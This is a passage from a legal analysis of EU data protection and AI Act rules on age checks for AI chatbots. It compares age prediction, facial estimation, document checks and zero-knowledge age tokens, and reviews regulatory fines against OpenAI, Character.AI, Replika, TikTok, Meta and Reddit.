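| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on sexual material, and the marking duty for older AI systems |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the only Article 50 duty delayed was the duty to mark generated content, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. The duty to tell people that a chatbot is AI was not delayed. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the new bans have no detailed guidance yet because the 2025 guidelines do not cover them.

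The postponement has more effect on emotion recognition outside work and education, which the Act permits but classes as high-risk. A companion app that infers sadness from its user's voice must already tell the user that it does so, but does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, such as risk management and human oversight.

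## Can minors be protected without collecting more data about everyone?

A provider looking for minors among its users has to assess adults too, because it cannot tell in advance which accounts belong to minors. In the earlier example of a service with a million accounts, 100,000 of them belonging to minors, the software examines nine adults for every minor. Under EU law, the provider should protect the minors while processing no more data than necessary about any of its users.

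The provider can ease this conflict by making the service safer for everyone, so that less depends on age, or by learning users' ages through a method that reveals little else about them.

### How much data an age check may use

Under the data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) GDPR, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, so the purpose determines how much data a provider may use. A provider choosing between adult and under-18 versions of a chatbot needs to know only whether each user is under 18. A vaguer purpose, such as OpenAI's "to give you an age-appropriate experience", could justify collecting far more. The EDPB therefore wants the purpose to be specific and explicit, so that it determines which age-related data the provider collects.

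The GDPR's purpose limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(b), restricts the reuse of data. If a 34-year-old writes to an AI about her cancer treatment to get an answer, using that message to guess her age is a different purpose. Under Article 6(4), whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one depends on factors such as the link between them, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for her. A provider that announces from the start that it will estimate ages is in a better position, but only for conversations that take place after the announcement.

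The EDPB also wants safety measures to be the least intrusive available and "always" effective. The necessity test for legitimate interests has a similar requirement on intrusiveness. Where the law mandates an age check, the EDPB considers it necessary only if it is effective. The same should apply to voluntary checks, since a provider can hardly need data for a method that does not work.

The EDPB's example of a disproportionate check is a service that tests everyone's age even though all its content is suitable for everyone. Some of what a general chatbot can do is risky, so the example does not rule out age prediction for chatbots, but it does suggest that the provider should wait before predicting a user's age. In its June 2025 comments on the Commission's draft guidelines on minors, the EDPB proposed that measures target the specific content, areas or features that pose identifiable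 risks. Under that approach, the provider needs no age label for the 34-year-old until she asks for something it would refuse a minor.

### Can profiling satisfy a rule against profiling?

The hardest principle in the EDPB's statement for age prediction to meet is that age assurance should give providers no additional means to profile people. Age prediction fails a strict reading of this principle because it is itself profiling.

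The statement also supports a narrower reading. The EDPB says age checks should not provide additional means to achieve "purposes unrelated to the age assurance itself". Under this reading, a provider could predict users' ages if it used the predictions only for age assurance. The software would produce only the teen mode setting, and the provider would delete the score and any list of topics soon afterwards. This reading is more plausible, because the EDPB lists age estimation as one of the main categories of age assurance and does not call it unlawful.

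Even the narrower reading is hard to satisfy. The EDPB adds that the data used to check people's age should not reveal more about them than necessary, as far as possible even after a data breach. A stolen list of teen mode settings would show which users are probably children, and if it included the topics behind each prediction, it would also show who had asked about cancer, debt or divorce. The EDPB expects such breaches to happen as age checks spread, and suggests a no-log policy, under which nobody keeps the personal data used for a check once it is complete. Age prediction can follow this policy only in part, because the conversations it uses remain in the user's chat history.

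In its June 2025 comments, the EDPB went beyond its warning that estimation may intrude more than verification, and proposed to "generally discourage" algorithmic age estimation. It cited the high rates of false positives and false negatives at the time and the degree of interference. More accurate software would weaken the objection about errors but not the one about interference, because it would still have to examine everyone. The Commission did not adopt the proposal, and its final guidelines accept estimation for medium risks. The EDPB called its comments a preliminary assessment made to a tight deadline, so they carry less weight than the statement.

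Age prediction has an important advantage: most users don't have to do anything. Lueks and colleagues point out that it works with data the service already has, and that it is probably hard to evade because nobody can easily change an account's whole history. It can also detect when a child starts using an adult's account, which a single check at registration cannot do. If the million-account service checked everyone's passport instead, 900,000 adults would have to show a document. With age prediction at the looser threshold, at most the 45,000 adults whom the software had misclassified would have to.

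The GDPR regulates each use of data as well as its collection, which weakens the argument that the provider already holds the data it would use to predict age. Lueks and colleagues also warn that age prediction probably works better with more data, which gives providers a reason to collect and store more, and an excuse not to minimise. Someone who deletes her chats every week leaves the software little data to predict from, so a provider that defaults to teen mode when in doubt would in effect penalise her for protecting her privacy.

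In a 2024 Australian survey cited by Lueks and colleagues, only about 16% of adults were comfortable with technology that tracks their online activity to guess their age. Single-use age tokens were the most acceptable method in every age group. The question was about online activity in general, so people might object less if a chatbot provider used only its own records, or they might object more because of what they tell chatbots.

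### Six approaches compared

A chatbot provider has at least six options, including not checking age at all. The table describes a reasonably well-designed version of each.

| Approach | Data used | Certainty | Ease of evasion | Who is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A date of birth or a ticked box | Very low | Very easy: a false date is enough | Nobody who is willing to lie |
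| Age prediction | Activity, and perhaps conversations, of every unverified user | Low to medium | Hard on an old account, easier on a new one | Adults who seem young or have little history |
| Facial estimation | A selfie or short video | Low to medium, and weakest near 18 | Fairly easy with an older friend's help | Adults who look young, and people without a camera |
| Document check | An identity document, often with a selfie | High | Needs an adult's help or a borrowed document | People without suitable papers |
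| Age token | A yes-or-no proof, after one earlier check | High if the earlier check was good | Needs an adult's help or device | People without papers, a suitable phone or an issuer |
| Safe defaults for all | None about age | Not needed | Nothing to evade | Nobody, but adults lose some features |

Facial estimation collects less data than a document check but is unreliable for teenagers. In tests by the US standards institute NIST, cited by Lueks and colleagues, even the best algorithms of 2024 misjudged teenagers' ages by about three to five years on average. More certain methods can still be evaded, because an adult can pass the check and hand the phone or account to a child. Lueks and colleagues conclude that no method can make evasion impossible, and that slightly less reliable systems with far fewer side effects are the better choice. They prefer parental controls on the child's device,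 then checks that run entirely on a device, then tokens with strong privacy guarantees. But parental controls do nothing for children whose parents never set them up, and they can harm a gay teenager who is looking for support in secret.

Minors try harder to evade an age check when they have more to lose by accepting the result. KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment from Georgetown University, distinguishes blocking minors from giving them safer defaults, and notes that users may have less incentive to get around safer defaults if these do not make the service worse for them. Teen mode mostly consists of safer defaults. A 15-year-old has much less reason to evade it for help with equations than for sexual role play. A provider therefore needs a robust check for role play much more than for homework, and requiring the same level of certainty for the whole account would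 be too strict for some features or too lax for others.

Safe defaults for all are the only approach in the table that avoids the conflict completely. In *The Commission's approach to age assurance*, the legal scholar Stalla-Bourdillon criticises the Commission for not explaining how far such defaults could replace age checks. In her view, the Commission's guidelines overstate how proportionate age estimation and verification are. She also objects that they present the difference between the two as a matter of accuracy, without clearly stating that estimation may be profiling. She argues that data protection law already entitles adults to many of the protections recommended for minors. Tracking and push notifications would be off by default for everyone, and nobody would face manipulative design. Only three kinds of measure would then depend on age: information written for minors, limits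 on contact between age groups, and age-appropriate content.

The list is even shorter for a private chatbot, because users do not meet one another and the provider can explain the service simply to everyone. Several of OpenAI's rules for teenagers, such as not fostering emotional dependence and not suggesting that the chatbot is conscious, could also be the default for adults. The remaining difficulty is content that many adults may legitimately want, such as sexual role play. If adults can turn it on without an age check, a 15-year-old can too. The provider has to either remove it for everyone or ask for proof of age when someone tries to turn it on, which affects only the people who want to use it.

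### How a token proves age and nothing else

In its most private form, an age token would work like this for the 34-year-old:

1. A body that knows her date of birth, such as a bank or government agency, puts it in a digitally signed credential and sends this to a wallet app on her phone.
2. She asks the chatbot for a feature reserved for adults. The provider sends her phone a random number and asks for proof that the holder is at least 18.
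3. Her phone calculates the proof from the credential and the random number. Her name, her date of birth and the issuer's signature stay on the phone.
4. The provider checks the proof with the issuer's public key and switches the feature on.

The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the phone holds a date of birth *b*, a secret key *k* and the issuer's valid signature *s* on *b* and *k*, and that *b* is at least 18 years before today.

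A much simpler proof shows how this is possible. Each power of 2 is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The phone holds the secret number 7, and everyone knows the public number 2⁷, which is 13. The phone picks a random number, say 5, and sends 2⁵, which is 9. The provider replies with a random challenge, say 3. The phone calculates 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, it divides 26 by 11 and sends the remainder, 4. The provider checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder after division by 23, which is 16.

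The provider cannot work out the 7 from the answer, because the random 5 hides it. A phone without the secret could prepare a correct answer to only one of the eleven possible challenges. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trial and error, so real systems use very large ones. They also disguise the credential differently each time, so two proofs from the same phone look unrelated, a property engineers call unlinkability. Even if the bank and the chatbot provider compared all their records, they could not tell from the proofs that this customer had used this chatbot.

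Many tokens are simpler and less private. In batch issuance, the issuer sends the phone a set of single-use tokens, each with a serial number and a statement that the holder is over 18. The chatbot provider sees a new number each time, so it cannot use the number to recognise the user. But Lueks and colleagues count this as weaker protection because the issuer knows which numbers it gave to whom. If the issuer and the provider pooled their lists, or a thief stole both, they could connect the user's name with her conversations. A token she used repeatedly would be even less private, because different services could use it to track her from one to another, as Stalla-Bourdillon points out.

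### The EU age verification app

The Commission has developed an age verification app as a stopgap until people can use the EU Digital Identity Wallet. Every member state has to offer the wallet, a general app for official documents, by the end of 2026. The age verification app proves that its user is 18 or older. A company can use that proof to treat adults and minors differently in its chatbot, but not to enforce a minimum age of 13, like the one in ChatGPT's terms. The EDPB pointed out this limitation in June 2025 and said it was unclear whether the wallet would solve the problem.

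Under the draft guidelines that the EDPB was commenting on, the issuer would not learn where people used their proof, and mechanisms would prevent platforms from tracking them. But Stalla-Bourdillon noted in 2025 that the technical specifications only recommended zero-knowledge proofs, and that batch issuance was planned for the short term. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, had built a demonstration with zero-knowledge proofs, but in 2024 it considered such "double anonymity" systems not yet fully mature. In March 2026 Lueks and colleagues found that the version on trial in five member states still did not guarantee unlinkability.

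Only a small number of member states offered the app by November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Commission study puts the median cost of an age check*), so a chatbot provider cannot yet make it the only way out of teen mode. The provider could accept the app where it exists, alongside a selfie or document check. Many adults would then not need to show their face or passport.

### Seven cents a check

Rijo was reporting on an independent study that Owen Bennett wrote for the Commission, which published it on 4 November 2026. The study estimates the median cost of an age check at about €0.07, based on experience in the United Kingdom. Most small and medium-sized services would pay a few hundred to a few thousand euros to set up a ready-made system, while building one in-house can cost six figures. Bennett acknowledges that there is little rigorous data, and most of the cost evidence comes from the UK and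 Australia.

At that price, checking each of the million accounts once would cost €70,000, and checking only the 135,000 that the software flagged at the looser threshold would cost €9,450. One check for each of the roughly 185.6 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search features would cost about €13 million. These sums leave out set-up costs, repeated checks and users who give up halfway, but they make it hard for a large provider to argue that it must profile people because other methods are too expensive.

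The study is less useful on whether age checks are justified. The European Commission's web page presenting it, *Independent study on the impact of age assurance on fundamental rights*, lists as a key insight that an age assurance framework can be proportionate and respect fundamental rights if it has suitable safeguards. But Rijo quotes Bennett as writing that the study "will not engage the prior question" of whether mandating age assurance is a proportionate policy. The study also leaves out how age limits affect children's access to content. It is therefore evidence about how to limit the harm from compulsory checks, and lawmakers still have to decide whether to require them.

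The study warns that companies may reuse age data for profiling, and three of its 13 recommendations concern data protection. According to the European Commission, it also recommends rolling out the EU system faster in all member states and offering other ways to enrol, including manual enrolment at local offices. People who cannot set up the app alone would otherwise depend on more intrusive methods.

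### An impact assessment, one signal at a time

Article 35 GDPR requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, and the EDPB considers that age assurance often meets this threshold. The provider must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to users and explain how it will reduce them. If a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires the provider to consult the data protection authority before processing begins.

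For the chatbot in the running example, the assessment should begin with the possible harms. Suppose the provider has identified two, extreme dieting advice and sexual role play. It asks new users for their date of birth and is considering three further kinds of signal. The figures below are invented, but a provider could get real ones by testing its software on accounts whose users' ages it knows. Each version that uses prediction wrongly flags 5% of adults as minors, or 45,000 people.

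| Signals used | Minors found | Gain from the new signal | What the provider newly examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated age | 40,000 | 40,000 | A date typed at registration |
| Plus hours of use | 70,000 | 30,000 | When people use the chatbot |
| Plus topics | 85,000 | 15,000 | What they talk about |
| Plus message text | 88,000 | 3,000 | Everything they write |

Asking users their age costs little and collects little data, and the provider could collect even less by asking only whether they are 18 or over. The question identifies the 40,000 minors who answer truthfully and restricts no adults who answer truthfully. The software then has to examine the other 960,000 accounts, which belong to 60,000 minors who lied and 900,000 adults.

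Checking hours of use identifies half of those 60,000 minors but also wrongly flags 45,000 adults. Adults therefore make up 60% of the 75,000 people flagged at this stage. That share is much higher than in the earlier examples because the truthful minors have already identified themselves, and the software is searching only for the rest. A log of hours can also reveal night shifts or insomnia. Instead of a full log, the provider could use a summary of a few weeks, such as the share of activity that falls within school hours.

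Using topic labels identifies another 15,000 minors, a substantial gain. But some of these labels are health data, which the provider may not use without an exception under Article 9, however many minors they reveal. The provider should therefore test whether a single label, "schoolwork", gives most of the benefit. Like a filter for sensitive messages, using only this label would not remove the legal difficulty, but the provider would learn and keep much less.

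Analyzing the full text identifies only 3,000 more minors. The provider examines 320 accounts for each additional minor it finds, compared with 64 for topics and 32 for hours of use. It would also have to run a second analysis on everything people write, including about their families and friends. A provider that assessed this step honestly would reject it.

The provider then has to compare the remaining signals with methods that don't use prediction. Suppose it switches off sexual role play by default and lets adults unlock it with an age token, and 200,000 do. At the median price this costs €14,000, and the provider learns one fact about each of them. Some minors will borrow an adult's phone, but the 15-year-old can no longer get in with a false date of birth. If tokens are available, the provider would struggle to show that it needs to analyse 960,000 people's habits to protect minors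 from this feature.

Dieting advice is different because users don't switch it on. They may ask for it in any conversation, and the provider has to decide then how to answer. It could give everyone the cautious answer and offer a calorie target only to users who have proved their age. If it finds that this deprives too many adults of useful advice, it has a reasonable case for using hours of use, and perhaps the schoolwork label, to decide whom to treat more carefully. That case depends on whether an adult mistaken for a minor loses little and can easily correct the mistake.

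The reliability of an assessment depends largely on who supplies the figures. The children's rights organisation 5Rights Foundation, in its *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), cites earlier research showing that companies interpret the best interests of the child in self-serving ways. A provider that has already built an age prediction system has the same temptation to overstate how much each signal helps, so an authority that receives the assessment should ask for the test results behind it.

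### The case for stronger checks and the case against them

Children's rights organisations argue that services cannot respect children's rights without recognising that children use them. The foreword to 5Rights Foundation's *Age Assurance as a spectrum* (2026) calls this recognition "a moral and legal imperative" and accuses companies of a lucrative "selective amnesia" about their users' ages. On this view, it is odd for companies that know so much about people to claim not to know how old they are. 5Rights accepts self-declared age only for low-risk services. It lists chatbots built into social media among the features that often pose high risks, and wants such features off by default for children. A study summarised in the University of Exeter's *Age assurance online needs to be child rights respecting, new study says* similarly found that self-declaration is far too weak to meet legal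 duties such as those in the DSA.

This argument supports better age checks but gives little support to age prediction. 5Rights Foundation wants services to remove harmful features for everyone first and use age checks only for the risks that remain. For those checks, it prefers third-party methods that preserve privacy and are anonymous where possible. It doubts that age inference is fair to children who develop differently from their peers, and it calls invasive profiling unlawful. That legal claim is too broad, because no EU court has ruled on age prediction and much depends on the signals used. The foundation also objects to invisible checks, because children need to understand what is happening and why. This objection applies to age prediction, which is convenient because most users never notice it.

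Civil liberties groups object to the checks themselves. Hancock (2025), in *Privacy is For the Children (Too)*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, compares age verification to a hammer that forces adults and young people alike into what a government considers appropriate. Her colleague Schmon (2026), in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, expects the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, to put services behind age gates and undermine the privacy of all users. Meineck (2026), in *EU-Kommission spielt Gefahren für Grundrechte herunter*, accuses the Commission of playing down the dangers in its impact assessment for the bill and ignoring milder measures. (The bill itself and the European Data Protection Supervisor's view of it come up below.)

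Two of the civil liberties arguments against age checks apply especially strongly to chatbots. The first is that governments can extend the restrictions once the checks exist. Lueks and colleagues note that authorities in some countries already censor information about reproductive health and gender identity in the name of protecting children. If every chatbot account carried a reliable age label, a government could order providers to withhold such information from every minor at once. The second is that the checks can exclude people who lack identity documents. An estimated 11% of US adults have no driving licence or similar photo ID, and in Europe, migrants and homeless people are among those least likely to have suitable papers. They may also have the most reason to take difficult questions to a chatbot instead of an official.

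Both arguments are much stronger against an age check that covers a whole account than against an optional token for a few features. An adult without papers who cannot unlock sexual role play loses something, but can still ask about chemotherapy, asylum or contraception. The children's rights case for age checks is strongest for those few features, where an error exposes a minor to something the provider itself considers unsuitable. For most other conversations, including nearly all those about spreadsheets and homework, neither side has given a good reason for the provider to know a user's age.

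## What have regulators and courts penalised so far?

European authorities have fined several companies over their treatment of minors, mostly for failing to find out which users were minors or for exposing the data of users they knew were minors. No known published decision has ruled on a provider that predicts its users' ages from their behaviour. Such a provider has to rely on related cases for guidance, and companies have challenged many of those in court.

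### ChatGPT in Italy, from the block to the annulment

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took the service offline there. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), another reason for the order was that ChatGPT had no age check. OpenAI intended the service for people over 13, but without a check, younger children might receive answers unsuited to their development.

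ChatGPT returned at the end of April 2023, after OpenAI had accepted conditions that included an age gate. The investigation continued, and on 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The judgment that later annulled this decision, Tribunale di Roma (2026), lists the infringements the Garante had found:

- OpenAI did not notify the Garante of the data breach of March 2023 (Article 33 GDPR);
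- it did not prove that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it began (Articles 5(2) and 6);
- its privacy policy was deficient (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13);
- it had no system for verifying users' ages (Articles 24 and 25(1));
- it did not carry out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023 (Article 83(5)(e)).

Articles 24 and 25(1) require a controller to take measures appropriate to the risks and to build data protection into the design of its service. Neither mentions age, but the Garante reasoned that a service with these risks must do something to find out which users are children. It did not need a special law on age checks to reach that conclusion, and other authorities can argue the same way.

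In March 2025 the Rome court suspended the Garante's fine against OpenAI, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision because the Garante had lacked the power to adopt it. The Garante had served its charges on 26 January 2024, but on 15 February the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU. The court held that the one-stop shop applied from then on and that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland.

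The Garante had argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date, and had sent the Irish authority only the files on continuing ones. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It also found the distinction impractical, because a judge would have to decide what kind of infringement had taken place before knowing which authority was competent to investigate it. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision.

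OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, one of which challenged the finding on age checks. The court accepted the first and did not examine the other nine. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out in June 2026 that the court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. OpenAI can't cite the judgment as approval of its early age checks, although the Garante has lost its decision as a precedent. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a notice on the authority's website, describes the decision as "temporarily removed", which suggests that the authority does not regard the matter as closed.

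For age prediction, the judgment matters mainly because it confirms that the Irish authority would normally lead on a complaint about ChatGPT, even if a user in Milan filed it with the Garante. The Garante could still act in cases that substantially affect people only in Italy, and could adopt urgent provisional measures under Article 66 GDPR.

The Garante had already used the urgent procedure over age in January 2021. After the death of a ten-year-old girl in Palermo, it ordered TikTok to stop processing the data of users in Italy whose age the company could not establish with certainty. TikTok asked all its Italian users for their date of birth again and promised to look into using AI to check ages. The order thus pushed TikTok towards something like age prediction, but did not decide whether age prediction would be lawful.

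### Replika and Character.AI

The Garante could more easily show its competence in its cases against two American companies that run chatbots with invented personalities, because neither had an establishment in the EU that would have triggered the one-stop shop.

Luka makes Replika, an app for talking to a virtual companion. In February 2023, the Garante Privacy issued an emergency order restricting the processing of data on everyone in Italy, partly because Replika had no way to verify users' ages. The regulator also objected that the app did not block users who said they were minors. On 10 April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained its model. Luka has challenged the fine, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) carries a note that the case is pending.

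The objection about users who said they were minors is the part of this case closest to age prediction. If a 15-year-old writes "I'm in year ten and I turn 16 in May", a provider that processes the message and carries on as before is in a weak position. But acting on such a message is very different from searching months of conversations for signs of youth, because the user volunteered the fact and the provider has to guess very little.

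Character.AI is the most recent AI case and the most instructive. The Garante opened its investigation in November 2024. The company explained that it asked for a date of birth at registration and that the system should have refused an account to anyone under 16 in the European Economic Area. But Mancino (2026) reports in *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele* that in a technical test in April 2025, a would-be user in Italy who gave an age of 15 could still register. The test user had not lied, and the system failed to act on the answer. This is a more basic fault than the obvious limit of self-declaration, which is how Mancino presents it.

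On 3 July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies €158,000 for breaking rules on informing users, taking measures appropriate to the risks, data protection by default, impact assessments and appointing an EU representative (Articles 5(2), 12 to 14, 24(1), 25(2), 27(1) and 35(1) GDPR, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*). The company had produced its impact assessment late, and the Garante considers that an impact assessment has to be part of the design from the beginning.

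The Garante also ordered Character Technologies to make three changes, according to Help Consumatori's *Intelligenza artificiale, il Garante privacy sanziona Character.AI* (2026). The company must make sure its age checks work properly, prevent minors it has blocked from trying again with a different date of birth, and make minors' profiles private by default. It had 120 days from receiving the decision to report what it had done, a deadline that fell in about November 2026.

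In October 2025, while this investigation was under way, Character.AI announced its age model and its ban on open-ended conversations for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The model classifies users partly by the kinds of characters they choose to talk to, combined with other data from the site or third parties, according to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. It applies to both new and existing users. Users' choice of characters can reveal much more than age, including their sexual interests, so it is at least as sensitive as a list of conversation topics.

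The Garante noted the changes the company had made during the investigation but still imposed its own measures. Its list of infringements does not include breaches of the rules that are hardest for age prediction to meet: those on data minimisation, legal basis, special category data and automated decisions. The Garante may not have assessed the model under those rules at all, so their absence from the list does not show that it approved of age prediction. An order to make age checks work properly also leaves open which checks are lawful.

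### Children's accounts on Instagram and TikTok

The Irish authority issued the two largest fines concerning minors, both mainly for how platforms handled the data of users who had registered as teenagers.

In September 2022, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €405 million over Instagram. Users aged 13 to 17 could switch to a business account, which gave them statistics about their posts, and Instagram published the email addresses or phone numbers of many who did. Ordinary accounts, including children's, were public by default. The authority found that Meta had broken the rules on transparency, data minimisation, design, default settings and impact assessments. When national authorities disagreed about the draft decision, the EDPB issued a binding decision requiring Ireland to add that Meta had no legal basis for publishing the contact details. The EDPB found that publishing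 them was not necessary to perform a contract and that Meta's legitimate interests did not justify it. Meta appealed to the Irish courts.

A year later the same authority fined TikTok €345 million for its practices between July and December 2020. TikTok had also made children's accounts public by default, so anyone could see what they posted. Its "Family Pairing" feature let an adult link their account to a child's and switch on private messages for users aged 16 and 17, without any check that the adult was a parent or guardian. The authority issued a reprimand and gave TikTok three months to bring its processing into line with the law. TikTok appealed as well. Whatever the courts decide about the fines, both platforms have made children's accounts private by default after the authority followed up on its decisions, according to GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny,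 Record Fines*.

The platforms in these cases already had an age under 18 for most of the children, so a better age check would not have helped them. The fault was in the settings the platforms applied to them. A chatbot provider that estimates age accurately but gives 15-year-olds a badly designed teen mode could face the same charge.

### How good did TikTok's age check have to be?

TikTok barred children under 13 and tried to keep them out by asking users for their date of birth. The Irish authority proposed to find that these checks complied with the GDPR. The Italian authority objected, and the EDPB settled the dispute in its *Binding Decision 2/2023*, adopted in August 2023.

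TikTok's age checks fell under Article 25(1) GDPR, which requires appropriate measures to put the data protection principles into effect. What is appropriate depends on factors including the risks, the cost and the "state of the art", meaning what good technology could achieve at the time. The EDPB seriously doubted that the checks were effective, because many children were at risk and a child could easily enter a false date of birth. But it did not have enough information about the state of the art in the second half of 2020 to conclude that TikTok had broken Article 25(1). The Irish authority therefore could not fine TikTok for the weak checks, though it could fine the company under Article 24(1) for neglecting the risks to younger children who got past them.

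The outcome favoured TikTok, but the same reasoning would help companies much less today. An authority that demands a better age check has to show that one was available, which is now far easier to do. The EU has its own age verification app, though only in some countries, and Bennett's study for the Commission found a median price of seven cents per check. Article 25(1) also counts against age prediction, because it requires measures that implement data protection principles, including data minimisation. If a cheap token can now do the same job as a model that analyses everyone's conversations, the provider will find it harder to argue that the model is appropriate.

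The EDPB found one further infringement, of the fairness principle in Article 5(1)(a). When children registered, a pop-up let them either make the account private or press "Skip", which left it public. The EDPB considered that this design nudged them towards the less private option. A provider with an adult version and a teen mode could face a similar objection if its prompt makes "verify with a selfie" large and bright but hides the way to contest the age prediction in small grey type.

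### British fines for the same failing

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU. Its data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has penalised weak age checks more directly. British decisions do not bind anyone in the EU, but they show another way to apply the same articles.

In April 2023 the ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million. It estimated that up to 1.4 million British children under 13 had used the platform in 2020, against TikTok's own rules, and found that TikTok had processed their data without asking for the parental consent the law required. The ICO did not have to prove what the best age check available in 2020 could do. TikTok appealed.

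The ICO used much the same argument for two fines in February 2026. It fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 for processing children's data without any age checks or parental consent. It fined Reddit £14.47 million. Reddit's terms excluded under-13s, but for years it had no robust way of keeping them out, so in the ICO's view it had no lawful basis for using their data. Both companies had also failed to assess the risks to children in time.

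Reddit said it would appeal. It argued that it had not asked users to prove their identity because it wanted to protect their privacy, and that the ICO was now insisting it collect more private information about every British user. Reddit's data minimisation did not prevent the fine. But the ICO had not told Reddit to infer users' ages from their posts, and a company can respond to such a decision by using age tokens or by making its service safe for children.

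The British approach would be harder to use in the EU against a chatbot's teen mode. It applies only when the children are too young to consent alone and the company relies on consent or has no other valid legal basis. A 15-year-old using the adult version of ChatGPT is above OpenAI's minimum age, and OpenAI does not rely on consent for ordinary conversations. An authority would therefore have to base its case on risk, as the Garante did.

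### What the Commission objects to under the DSA

The Commission's proceedings under the Digital Services Act are based on the platform's duty to protect minors, not on the data it holds. The Commission opens proceedings when it suspects an infringement. It must then investigate, and the company can offer binding commitments instead of waiting for a fine.

In February 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok, and in May 2024 against Meta over Facebook and Instagram. In both cases it suspected that the age-checking tools meant to keep minors away from unsuitable content were not reasonable, proportionate and effective. It also raised concerns about default privacy settings for minors and designs that may be addictive. In May 2025 it opened proceedings against four pornographic sites, Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos, which it suspected of letting visitors in if they clicked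 a button to say they were adults.

When it opened these cases, the Commission complained that the checks achieved too little, though a check could in principle also fail the proportionality test by intruding too much. Meta's case is the most relevant to age prediction, since Meta already uses software to look for teenagers who have given an adult's birthday. If the Commission demands better results from that software, it will have to say how much more data Meta may use to get them. In October 2025, the Commission also asked YouTube for information about its age assurance system, but that request does not allege a breach.

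In February 2026 the Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok on addictive design. It criticised features including infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications, which TikTok could remove or limit for all users without learning anyone's age.

Member states also act on their own. Italy's communications regulator has adopted technical rules on age assurance for pornography, enforceable since 1 February 2026 against all operators, wherever established, according to Legance's *Data Law* (2026).

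### Do the penalties favour checking too much?

The fines in these cases only partly support the conclusion that authorities punish companies for knowing too little about their users' ages but never for finding out too much.

| Service and authority | Fine | Did weak age checks count against it? | Other main failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Ireland (2022) | €405 million | No | Published children's contact details |
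| TikTok, UK (2023) | £12.7 million | Yes | No parental consent |
| TikTok, Ireland (2023) | €345 million | Only indirectly | Public accounts by default |
| ChatGPT, Italy (2024) | €15 million, annulled | Yes | No proven legal basis for training |
| Replika, Italy (2025) | €5 million, challenged | Yes, in the 2023 order | Did not block users who said they were minors |
| Imgur, UK (2026) | £247,590 | Yes | No parental consent |
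| Reddit, UK (2026) | £14.47 million | Yes | Late risk assessment |
| Character.AI, Italy (2026) | €158,000 | Yes | Late impact assessment |

Weak age checks appear in most rows, but the two Irish fines, which total €750 million and are many times larger than all the others combined, were both chiefly for exposing children's data. The Italian fines on AI services total about €20 million, of which the Rome court has annulled €15 million and Luka is contesting another €5 million. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary Cross-Border Data Forum published the day after the Rome judgment, is subtitled "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count leaves out Luka's fine, which no court had overturned, and predates the fine on Character.AI. Even with those two added, a large provider has so far faced little risk under the GDPR for checking ages badly.

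Authorities have also been strict about profiling in general. In October 2024 the Irish authority fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing its members' behaviour to target advertisements without a valid legal basis. Grindr and Xandr have been fined, or may yet be, for using more sensitive data in a similar way. All three companies profiled people, or helped others to do so, for money. An authority would be more lenient towards a provider that profiles users to keep a 15-year-old away from dangerous advice.

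A Spanish case suggests that a regulator would not necessarily approve of predicting every user's age, even to keep people safe. In 2020 the supermarket chain Mercadona tried out facial recognition cameras to spot people whom a court had banned from its premises, usually after a theft or an assault on staff. The software had to scan the face of everyone who walked in, including children. The Spanish data protection authority considered this neither necessary nor proportionate, and in 2021 Mercadona paid €2.5 million. The case differs from age prediction because the cameras identified people by their faces, which brings in the strict rules on biometric data, and because being stopped at a shop door is worse than getting a guarded answer about dieting from an AI. But in both cases a company examines everybody to find a small group, for the sake of people's safety.

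The absence of a penalty for age prediction is weak evidence of whether the practice is lawful. OpenAI launched its system in January 2026 and initially excluded the EU. The Irish authority took two years to complete its TikTok inquiry, so a complaint made this year would be unlikely to produce a decision before 2028.

### The Irish authority's position on age prediction

The first decision on age prediction will probably come from Ireland, because OpenAI, Meta, Google and TikTok all have their European headquarters there. No formal Irish or Italian inquiry into age prediction is known.

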